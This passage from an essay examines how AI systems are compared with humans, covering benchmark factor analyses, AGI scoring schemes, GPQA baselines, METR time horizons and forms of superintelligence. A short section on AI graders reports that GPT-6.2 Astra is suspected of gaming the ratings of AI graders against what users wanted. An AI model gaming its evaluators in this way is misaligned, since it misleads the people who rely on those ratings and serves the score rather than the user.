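These times are long if the human range is only a dot on the scale. Chess ratings also suggest that the range is wide. A beginner might be rated 800, the highest human rating ever is 2,882, and the strongest engines are rated at around 3,600. Engines mostly play each other, so their ratings are only roughly comparable with people's, but the gap between the beginner and the best human is more than twice the gap between the best human and the engines.

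Yudkowsky could fairly reply that a chess champion differs from a beginner mostly by practice. Einstein would have lost to any decent club player on his first day of playing chess, so the range in chess isn't the range Yudkowsky was writing about. AI Impacts concluded that the human range is wide when measured by performance on tasks people care about, even though human brains are extremely similar. Small differences in brains and training evidently produce large differences in results. The distance between two people on the line therefore depends on whether it measures their brains or their performance, which the simple picture doesn't specify.

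The crossing times are also an unreliable guide to the future, because they depend on how fast the field was moving as well as how far it had to go. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score under the standard settings rose in about six months from under 1 per cent to above OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. That could mean the human range is narrow on this test, or that AI now advances much faster than it did when programmers wrote chess engines by hand. The history gives some reason to expect machines to spend time at intermediate levels, though not necessarily decades.

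### A general factor among AI models

The better evidence for a single scale comes from test scores. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. This pattern is the basis for *g*, the general factor of intelligence, and it is even stronger among AI models.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treated language models as the test-takers and benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models, as the tests. He had complete results for 19 models on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. He then looked for the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible:

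$$G(m) = \sum_j v_j\, z_{mj}$$

Here *z* is how many standard deviations model *m* scores above the average model on benchmark *j*, and *v* is that benchmark's weight. The five weights are almost equal, so *G* is close to a plain average. *G* captured 90 per cent of the variation, compared with the 40 to 60 per cent he gives for human *g*. GPT-4 scores 58 on a scale from 0 for the weakest model, Llama 2, to 100 for the strongest, o1-preview.

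A much larger study, by Ilić and Gignac in 2024, covered 591 models and 12 benchmarks. Krakauer reports that its general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation. Ilić and Gignac thought the factor reflected acquired knowledge more than reasoning, and proposed calling it "artificial general achievement".

These correlations are strong and useful, since a new model's score in mathematics is a fair guide to its score in programming. But correlations like these can arise without a single underlying ability. In children aged four to sixteen, for example, vocabulary, running speed and shoe size correlate strongly because all three increase with age. Similarly, newer language models are better at nearly everything because developers have spent more on them and worked to raise their scores on these benchmarks. The models also learn from much the same text. Krakauer acknowledges all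 of this.

Krakauer also looked at separate periods, which removes some of the effect of time. On four benchmarks, the first factor captured 92 per cent of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent among four models released after September 2024, when models that reason at length arrived. He sees this as a sign of growing specialisation, but accepts that the sample is too small to confirm the change. With only four models, the first factor must capture at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random.

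Even if a single general factor explained all the differences in ability among AI models, it would not place humans and machines on one scale, because such a factor describes how the members of one population differ from each other. Psychologists have found evidence of a general factor, or *g*, in mice, but it can't be used to compare a mouse with a person. An ability that doesn't vary within a population also adds nothing to that population's factor, so the models could all fail a test that any adult would pass, and their general factor would be just as strong.

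### Squirrels, calculators and trade-offs

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, rejected the idea of a single scale in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He regards intelligence as many kinds of thinking that vary independently. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which few people could do, and a pocket calculator is better than people at arithmetic. He therefore considers the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless.

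This goes too far, because a machine that outperformed people on every kind of thinking would be smarter than humans however many kinds there were, just as it would outperform them on any of Majumdar's mixes of tasks.

Kelly answers that engineers always face trade-offs, so no design can be best at everything. Goldfeder and colleagues support a similar conclusion with the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. But that average includes problems from worlds where, unlike in ours, the past is no guide to the future. Trade-offs also apply most strictly between designs with equal resources. A modern phone takes better photographs than most cameras of 1995 and is also a better calculator, map and music player than the separate devices of that time. A machine with enough computing power might similarly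 surpass people at every task, while being worse at each one than a specialised machine of the same size.

Kelly's objection is much stronger against claims about machines that are better than people in some respects and worse in others, as all machines so far have been.

### Are people general, or only good at human things?

The line also treats humans as the standard of generality, but Goldfeder and colleagues deny that humans are general at all. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, such as walking, seeing and planning. These abilities feel simple, although engineers have found them very hard to reproduce. People are poor at many things outside that range but seldom notice, because they compare themselves only with each other. The paper's main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that he is much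 better than other humans, who are bad at chess, but that he isn't good by the standard of computers, and that a program that beats him takes no great effort to write.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied in 2025 that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, no finite mind is good at everything, but a brain is general in the same sense as a computer because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

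A person with a pencil and enough paper could carry out any program, including a chess engine, by following its instructions one at a time. A laptop completes ten billion steps in a few seconds, but a person doing one step a second without sleep would need about 317 years. Hassabis and Musk may therefore be right about what a brain could do in principle, but that does not help Carlsen during a game. Any practical comparison of people with machines has a time limit, so Goldfeder and colleagues have the better argument.

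The claim that human generality is an illusion is less convincing. Humans evolved to gather food but also invented chess, calculus and the programs that beat Carlsen, which suggests that their range of abilities is unusually wide, even if it is a small part of what is possible. "General" can reasonably mean wide. The argument does imply that a test made of human abilities gives a machine no credit for things that people can't do.

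### Ten abilities, scored separately

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, accept that limit and explicitly measure machines against people. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They make this precise with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the model behind most modern intelligence tests. It puts general intelligence (*g*) at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

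They chose ten broad abilities, leaving out physical ones such as touch and movement, and gave each a weight of 10 per cent. They divided each ability into narrower tasks adapted from tests for people, such as recalling the gist of a story, transcribing speech or keeping a musical beat. Anyone can assess a system by hand against the task descriptions. Because there is no fixed set of questions, it is harder for developers to train for the test, but two assessors might disagree.

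| Ability (maximum 10 each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

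Most notably, both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. Training had given both models a great deal of knowledge, but neither could keep learning from new experience and retain what it learned, as adults do at a new job.

A third of the 30-point gain came from sight and hearing. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* lists support for images and audio among GPT-5's main improvements, along with mathematics and handling much more text at once. The scale counts seeing and hearing as a fifth of general intelligence, which is debatable. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, earned a university degree and wrote a dozen books, but she could have lost up to 20 points on this scale for reasons largely unrelated to how well she thought.

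The score also has a ceiling at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 gets the maximum of 10 for mathematics, and a machine that proved theorems no human could prove would also get 10. The scale can therefore show how close a machine is to human level but not whether it is superintelligent.

The published scores are now old. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the machine scores from the original table. Newer models would presumably do better on reasoning, given their results on Chollet's puzzles, but nobody seems to have published an updated total.

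In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a different list of ten abilities, which includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). They don't count speed as a separate ability, because it depends partly on hardware. They would give the same unpublished tasks to machines and to a sample of people representing adults who have finished secondary school, then report what percentage of the sample the machine outperforms on each ability. So far they have shown only hypothetical results, and they think existing tests are inadequate for several of the ten abilities, including learning and attention. The difference between the two expert groups' lists gives Kelly some support, because it shows that even people who want to compare machines with humans ability by ability have not agreed on what the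 abilities are.

### How the arithmetic decides who is "human-level"

Reaching an overall verdict from a list of scores requires combining them. One system might outperform 95, 95 and 20 per cent of people on tests of three abilities, while another outperforms 70 per cent on each.

| Way of combining | Uneven system (95, 95, 20) | Even system (70, 70, 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the percentiles | 70 | 70 |
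| Mean in standard deviations | 0.82 above average | 0.52 above average |
| Geometric mean | 56.5 | 70 |
| Lowest score | 20 | 70 |
| Highest score | 95 | 70 |

The two systems have the same mean score. Converting percentiles to standard deviations, which assumes that each ability follows a bell curve, puts the uneven system ahead, because the step from the 70th to the 95th percentile is larger in standard deviations than the percentiles suggest. The geometric mean (the cube root of the three scores multiplied together) puts it well behind, and judged by its lowest score, it isn't human-level. None of these calculations is wrong. An employer who can give the third kind of task to a person may prefer the uneven system, while someone who wants a machine to work alone should probably look at the lowest score.

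Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the plain average used by Hendrycks and colleagues because it lets strength in mathematics make up for having no long-term memory. For GPT-5, which had an earlier total of 58, he gets 16 with the geometric mean and 0 with the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. The 16 is less meaningful than it seems because it depends on the tiny positive number he substitutes for zeros, which would otherwise make the geometric mean zero. Substituting 1 per cent would have given GPT-5 a score of about 39.

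His objection applies to intermediate scores but not to a score of 100, because each ability earns at most 10 points and a system must get full marks on all ten to reach 100. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) interprets the test as requiring parity across the whole profile. GPT-5's 57 per cent is an intermediate score, so it doesn't mean that the model was 57 per cent of the way to AGI in any sense that predicts when the rest will follow.

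If "human-level" required being above the median on every ability, most people would not qualify, because most have at least one ability below it. One of the profiles Burnell and colleagues describe is a system above the human median on all ten abilities. If the ten were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet that standard. If every pair correlated at 0.5, which is closer to what psychologists find, about one in eleven would.

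Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose reporting the unevenness as a number of its own. They express each of a model's scores as *z*, the number of standard deviations above or below the human average, and measure how widely those values spread around their mean:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z_i - \bar{z}\right)^2}$$

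Their worked example uses two tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on Chollet's original puzzles. Its mean score was 0.49, which is above human level, even though it did worse than most people on the puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 on the same tests, which raised the mean to 1.38 and cut the jaggedness from 1.50 to 0.91.

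Two tests are far too few to characterise a model, and Morris and colleagues use them only to illustrate the method. The tests also have different comparison groups. The mathematics competition is for strong school students, and scoring two standard deviations above them is much more impressive than scoring two above the general public, so averaging the two figures mixes different units. The method also cuts off scores more than about three standard deviations from the human average, to stop extreme results from dominating. This is sensible for describing current models, but it hides the kind of lead that would make a machine superintelligent.

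A single ability can also be uneven. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) starts from the common experience of a model answering one question correctly and then confidently getting a very similar one wrong. In a 2023 field experiment, GPT-4 improved management consultants' work on many tasks. But on one that looked no harder, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who did not. They could not have predicted this from an average score for "business analysis".

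Morris and colleagues think jaggedness will probably last, though it could be temporary, since a sufficiently advanced system might learn whatever it was bad at. They suggest treating a model's general level as a floor, with some abilities well above it. This is a reasonable way to define generality, but it changes what reaching human level would mean. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already. By the time a machine's weakest ability reaches the human median, most of its other abilities may far exceed people's, and there may never be a period when it is about as capable as a person across all tasks.

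## How tests compare AI systems with people

To judge whether a machine is above or below human level at a task, researchers must first measure how well people do it. They usually give people and machines the same exam.

### An exam with two sets of experts

GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", is one of the best-known exams of this kind. David Rein and colleagues released it in 2023. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions and tried to make them very hard to answer with a search engine. Each question has four options, so guessing would earn 25 per cent. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the original human results. People who had a PhD in the relevant field, or were working towards one, got 65 per cent right, or 74 per cent after discounting clear mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Highly skilled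 people from other fields got only 34 per cent, although they could search the whole web and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

Developers mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 especially hard questions. GPT-4 scored 39 per cent when the test came out. In November 2025, Google reported 91.9 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, which left later models little room to score higher.

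The method used to select Diamond's questions distorts both human scores. Rein and colleagues generally kept a question only if the experts got it right (or saw afterwards where they had gone wrong) and most of the non-experts got it wrong. This is a sensible way to find questions that are hard but fair, but it removed most of the questions that the non-experts had answered correctly, so they score about 22 per cent, worse than guessing. It also removed many that the experts had missed, which is partly why they score about 81 per cent.

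In 2024 OpenAI recruited PhD-level experts to answer the GPQA Diamond science questions, and they scored about 70 per cent. OpenAI's new model o1 scored 78 per cent, so the company announced that o1 had surpassed human experts on the test.

| People compared with o1 | Their score on Diamond | o1, at 78 per cent, is |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with web access | 22% | Far above human level |
| Experts recruited by OpenAI | 70% | Above human level |
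| Experts who checked the questions for Rein and colleagues | 81% | Below human level |

OpenAI's baseline is probably the fairer of the two expert scores, because its experts had no part in choosing the questions. But OpenAI published little about who the experts were or how hard they tried. Pay, time and tools also affect human scores. A chemist with a free afternoon, a library and a bonus for each correct answer will do better than the same chemist rushing through the questions for a flat fee.

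Changing the time limit can reverse the result, even with the same people and the same machines. In 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, gave human experts and AI agents a set of machine-learning research problems called RE-Bench. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents made quick progress and then stalled, while the experts kept improving their solutions.

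Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in 2025 and found that many were neither rigorous nor well documented. They recommended, among other things, that researchers decide which population they want to measure before recruiting anyone, and publish enough detail for others to judge the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, lists the details to report: the number of people, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, the resources they could use, and any difference between their test and the AI system's. Most of these details would take a developer only a few sentences to publish. Under the standard, a developer without a human baseline should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the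 standard and found noticeable differences.

### Contests that people already enter

Contests largely solve the problem of motivation, because contestants have trained for years and want to win. The questions are also new, and the organisers mark the answers.

The International Collegiate Programming Contest gives teams of three university students five hours to solve as many problems as they can. At the 2025 world finals in Baku, the winning team, from St Petersburg State University, solved 11 of the 12 problems. OpenAI's models solved all 12 within the same time limit. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, including one that no student team solved. The contest's judging system marked the companies' programs, so there is little doubt that they worked. However, the contest did not equalise computing resources. Each student team shared one computer, and neither company published how much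 computing power its entry used.

The two best-known AI results at the International Mathematical Olympiad two months earlier came from Google and OpenAI, which each reported 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for a gold medal. The olympiad's own markers graded Google's proofs, and the organisers confirmed the score. They did not confirm OpenAI's score, which came from three former medallists chosen by the company. OpenAI's marking may have been just as fair, and it published the proofs for anyone to check. Five students got full marks, so a gold-medal score did not mean that an AI system had beaten the best students, let alone the best adult mathematicians, who can't enter.

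Both contests also consist of a few short problems that somebody has already solved. Their results are good evidence of ability to solve hard, well-defined puzzles, but much weaker evidence of ability to do work that takes weeks.

### How long the task would take a person

An exam score of 78 per cent and an olympiad score of 35 points have no common unit. Tests also become too easy within a few years, so no single test can show a long-term trend, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. METR therefore described every task by the time it takes a skilled person. An AI system's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate.

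The first step is to time people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity whose results a computer can check. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as four hours long. The shortest tasks take a few seconds. One of the longer tasks, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes in *The latest AI scaling graph*, is to write code that matches payments across time zones and currencies. It took people an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes.

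Next, METR runs the AI system six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where *t* is the time a person needs, *P* is the machine's predicted chance of success, *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half.

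The last step is to read off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50 and 80 per cent. For GPT-5 in 2025, these were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to METR figures posted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two points determine the whole curve, with *k* at about 0.815.

| Time a person needs | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
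| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The same curve puts the 99 per cent horizon at about half a minute, though METR doesn't report that figure because measuring it properly would take many more very short tasks. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate required, so a system with a two-hour horizon at a lower success rate may be unsuitable for a two-minute job that must not go wrong.

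The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it for the length of time a machine can work alone. When an AI agent succeeds at a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. A 50 per cent success rate is an average, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

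### Where the chart runs out of tasks

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the rise from GPT-3.5, which could do tasks that took a programmer about 30 seconds. The later values in this table come from METR's enlarged set of tasks, except the last, which comes from a newer and longer set.

| Model | Release | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
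| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | 16 hours or more |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The figure for Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein, who had moved from GPQA to METR, stressed that the measurement was "extremely noisy". METR first estimated the model's 50 per cent horizon at 14 and a half hours and its 80 per cent horizon at just over one hour. It later corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent (METR, 2026).

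The estimates are noisy because there are too few hard tasks. METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which requires many tasks that the model can do and many that it can't. According to METR's February progress report (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. When a model solves most of the long tasks, the upper part of the curve depends on only a few failures, and a single badly written task among them can move the estimate by hours. METR therefore warns that any figure above 16 hours from this set is unreliable. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the excitement about Mythos Preview's result, which is right at that limit.

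The estimates also depend on which tasks METR includes. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 per cent and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, although the models had not changed.

In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, which also cover tasks that a computer can't mark. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

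The models did much worse when the work called for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can check each answer immediately, but there is no such check for whether a research idea was worth pursuing.

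### How much to trust a time horizon

The time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take half an hour. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

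The human timings are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published under the pseudonym ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculates the horizons under different assumptions about the people timed. Counting their failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some professionals fail. If METR had consistently hired people who were faster or slower than typical, by as much as individuals normally differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, putting Opus 4.6 anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time hardly changes, because an error that affects every task equally raises or lowers the whole trend without changing its slope.

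In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the sample of people is small and biased and that the tasks are unrealistic, since they involve no other people or agents and rarely limit resources or penalize mistakes. He concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing of substance. That conclusion is too harsh, because the benchmark ranks models sensibly and shows that they have improved very fast at this kind of work. But his criticism of the tasks is sound, and METR had already listed the same differences from real work.

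The best check is how AI systems perform on real work. OpenAI tracks how often its coding agents complete its own researchers' tasks unaided. The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives a success rate of 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The rate was 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. So the task length at which success falls to 50 per cent is probably a few hours or less on OpenAI's own work, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

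In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates AI time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time. For real tasks, he finds a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

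Part of that gap comes from the choice of people. METR times professionals who are new to the task, as a freelancer would be, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If experts were ten times faster, everything else, including the messiness of real work, would account for only a factor of three or four. Naam's figures can also hide progress, because researchers tend to hand over harder tasks as the models improve, which can keep the success rate flat. His data are still more useful than METR's chart to an employer deciding how much work to delegate.

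### When people can no longer set the top mark

All these comparisons rely on people to supply a correct answer, a winning score or a completion time. People can no longer supply these reliably once a machine is clearly better than they are.

Exams are the first tests to become too easy for AI systems. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) notes that language models now score above 90 per cent on popular older tests, and introduces Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions from specialists in many fields. Very hard questions are also hard to check. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory, estimated that published research contradicted about 29 per cent of the exam's answers in chemistry and biology. A machine that knew the subject perfectly would lose marks on those questions, and examiners might mistake its correct answers for ignorance.

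One test is to give AI systems problems that nobody has solved. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* mentions that AI helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. The training data could not have contained the answer, and solving the problem goes beyond what people had managed. But the result is hard to turn into a measurement. A problem can stay open for 87 years because hundreds of people failed to solve it or because few people tried. Companies also announce the problems their systems solve but seldom list the ones they fail to solve. And "helped" doesn't specify how much the mathematicians contributed.

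Someone still has to check the solution, and for mathematics a computer can do most of that. In a *formal proof*, every step is written in a language such as Lean, and a small, well-tested program confirms that each one follows from the last, so no human needs to understand the argument. People do need to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, because a valid proof of a slightly different theorem is easy to mistake for a proof of the intended one. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI commentator Zvi mentions a claimed Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, obtained with Claude in November 2026. Experts should be able to check such a claim far faster than they could referee a long proof in ordinary prose. The method can't check anything that nobody can state formally, such as whether a theorem is interesting or a drug is worth developing.

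Machines can also compete against each other, as chess engines do. Under the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, the expected score of player *A* against player *B* depends only on the difference between their ratings:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

In the Elo rating system, a lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, counting a draw as half, whether the players are beginners or engines far stronger than any grandmaster. The scale has no upper limit, but it measures only how machines perform against the opponents they have played. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any professional. He used a trick found by another program, which researchers had trained to look for KataGo's weaknesses. KataGo's games against ordinary opponents had not revealed this weakness.

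Outside games, developers often have one AI model grade another's work. This is cheap and works on essays or plans that a formal checker can't handle, but the graded model may learn to produce whatever the grader rates highly. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi suspects this happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, which he finds very good at getting high ratings from AI graders, even when the user wanted something else.

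METR has tried a measure that compares AI agents with people without needing a maximum score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and people are better value above it. METR first applied the measure to a public project whose volunteers compete to train a small language model fastest, and who had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models, each given up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. GPT-5.5 achieved an improvement of about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent.

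The task has no perfect score, so the measure would still work if a machine became far better than the volunteers. But the measure depends on prices, so a machine could overtake people merely because electricity or chips became cheaper. The estimate of human effort is also very uncertain because it rests on interviews with two contributors and guesses generated by an AI model.

### Has AI already reached human level?

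Most of these tests compare machines with people at one kind of work. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue from such results that today's leading language models already have general intelligence.

They start from the assumption that humans have general intelligence, then drop requirements that no human meets, such as being perfect or knowing every subject. They also don't require a machine to think the way people do or to be superintelligent. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, says they use three levels of evidence instead of a single test. The first is literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what Turing's game tests. The second is expert performance, including olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which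 very few people achieve. They hold that the models have passed the first two levels, and that this is as much as anyone would ask of a human. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosophy blog Daily Nous quotes their conclusion that, "by reasonable standards", such systems are generally intelligent.

Other researchers who studied the same generation of models disagree. Genewein and colleagues wrote four months later that current models were not yet general enough to be AGI, and Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5 only 57 points out of 100.

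Much of this disagreement is about definition. Chen and colleagues can accept GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories and point out that a person with severe amnesia is still generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that such a person couldn't hold down most jobs. Both points are true. If a company released a model with an excellent long-term memory, the Hendrycks score would rise by up to ten points, but Chen and colleagues' verdict wouldn't change.

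One disagreement is over what a good test result shows. Chen and colleagues propose judging machines by the same kind of evidence as people. But an olympiad medal or a high IQ score is a guide to a person's other abilities only because people who are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others. GPT-6.2 Astra illustrates how that inference can fail for a machine. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the model "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". Zvi agrees that it solves extremely hard problems, but finds that it has great trouble working out what its user wants.

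More tests could settle this part of the dispute, but the results so far are mixed. On METR's new tasks, models do a week of checkable work but fail at judgement. According to the same Russian-language report, OpenAI's researchers still believe they are better than the models at choosing which directions to pursue, although one of them doubted that this would last. Chen and colleagues could fairly reply that many intelligent adults would also fail to design a useful AI test for METR, because METR's staff are specialists and the median adult is not. Their claim is therefore strongest when models are compared with an ordinary adult on written problems of limited length, and much harder to defend when the comparison is with a good professional who has a year's experience in the job.

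## Thinking faster, in greater numbers, or better than humans

A machine could outperform a good professional by having the same ideas sooner, sharing the work among many copies, or having ideas the professional would never reach. Bostrom's 2014 book describes three corresponding forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation across many very general fields. A *quality superintelligence* is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

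The distinction between speed and quality affects how people could make such machines safe. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) propose limiting an AI's memory and computing power to roughly what a person has. They concede that a machine limited to human speed could still be a quality superintelligence.

### Ten thousand times faster

Bostrom illustrates speed with a *whole brain emulation*, a computer simulation of a particular brain that is detailed enough to think as that brain does. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines an emulation running 10,000 times faster than the original brain and writing a PhD thesis in an afternoon. This is reasonable, since four hours at that speed amount to about four and a half years of unbroken thought. Bostrom also imagines the emulation watching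 a dropped teacup fall for several hours. This is a slight overestimate, since a one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds, or about an hour and a quarter at that speed.

Nobody has built such an emulation, and 10,000 is only an illustration. To estimate a real figure, people often compare neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with a processor that runs at two billion cycles a second. The ratio is ten million, but it doesn't measure relative thinking speed. Clock speed is a poor guide even for comparing two processors, and the brain, as Trazzi and Yampolskiy explain, has no central clock and does far more things at once than a processor does.

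A rough calculation shows how misleading the ratio can be. Suppose one processor core does one operation per tick, or 2 × 10⁹ a second. On Bostrom's 1998 estimate the brain does 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the core would need

$$\frac{10^{17}}{2\times10^{9}} = 5\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 19 months, to do one second of the brain's work. On Moravec's lower estimate of 10¹⁴ it would need 14 hours. Real chips do many operations per tick, and a data centre holds many thousands of chips, so this doesn't give the speed of a thinking machine either. The slowness of neurons matters most for work that has to proceed one step after another. In half a second a neuron can fire about 100 times, so whatever a brain does in that time must take no more than about 100 steps in a row.

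### Eight months of thinking and two of waiting

Even a mind that really was much faster would have to wait for the rest of the world. Suppose a research project takes ten months, of which eight are thinking and two are waiting for laboratory results. If the researcher thinks *k* times faster, the project takes

$$T = \frac{8}{k} + 2 \ \text{months}$$

| Thinking speed | Length of project | Overall gain |
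|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 months | 1× |
| 10 times faster | 2.8 months | 3.6× |
| 100 times faster | 2.08 months | 4.8× |
| A million times faster | 2.00 months | 5.0× |

Bostrom (2009), in a short essay that shares the title *Superintelligence* with his later book, called human brain power arguably the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilisation. In this project, thinking is the chief limit only until it becomes four times faster, after which most of the time is spent waiting.

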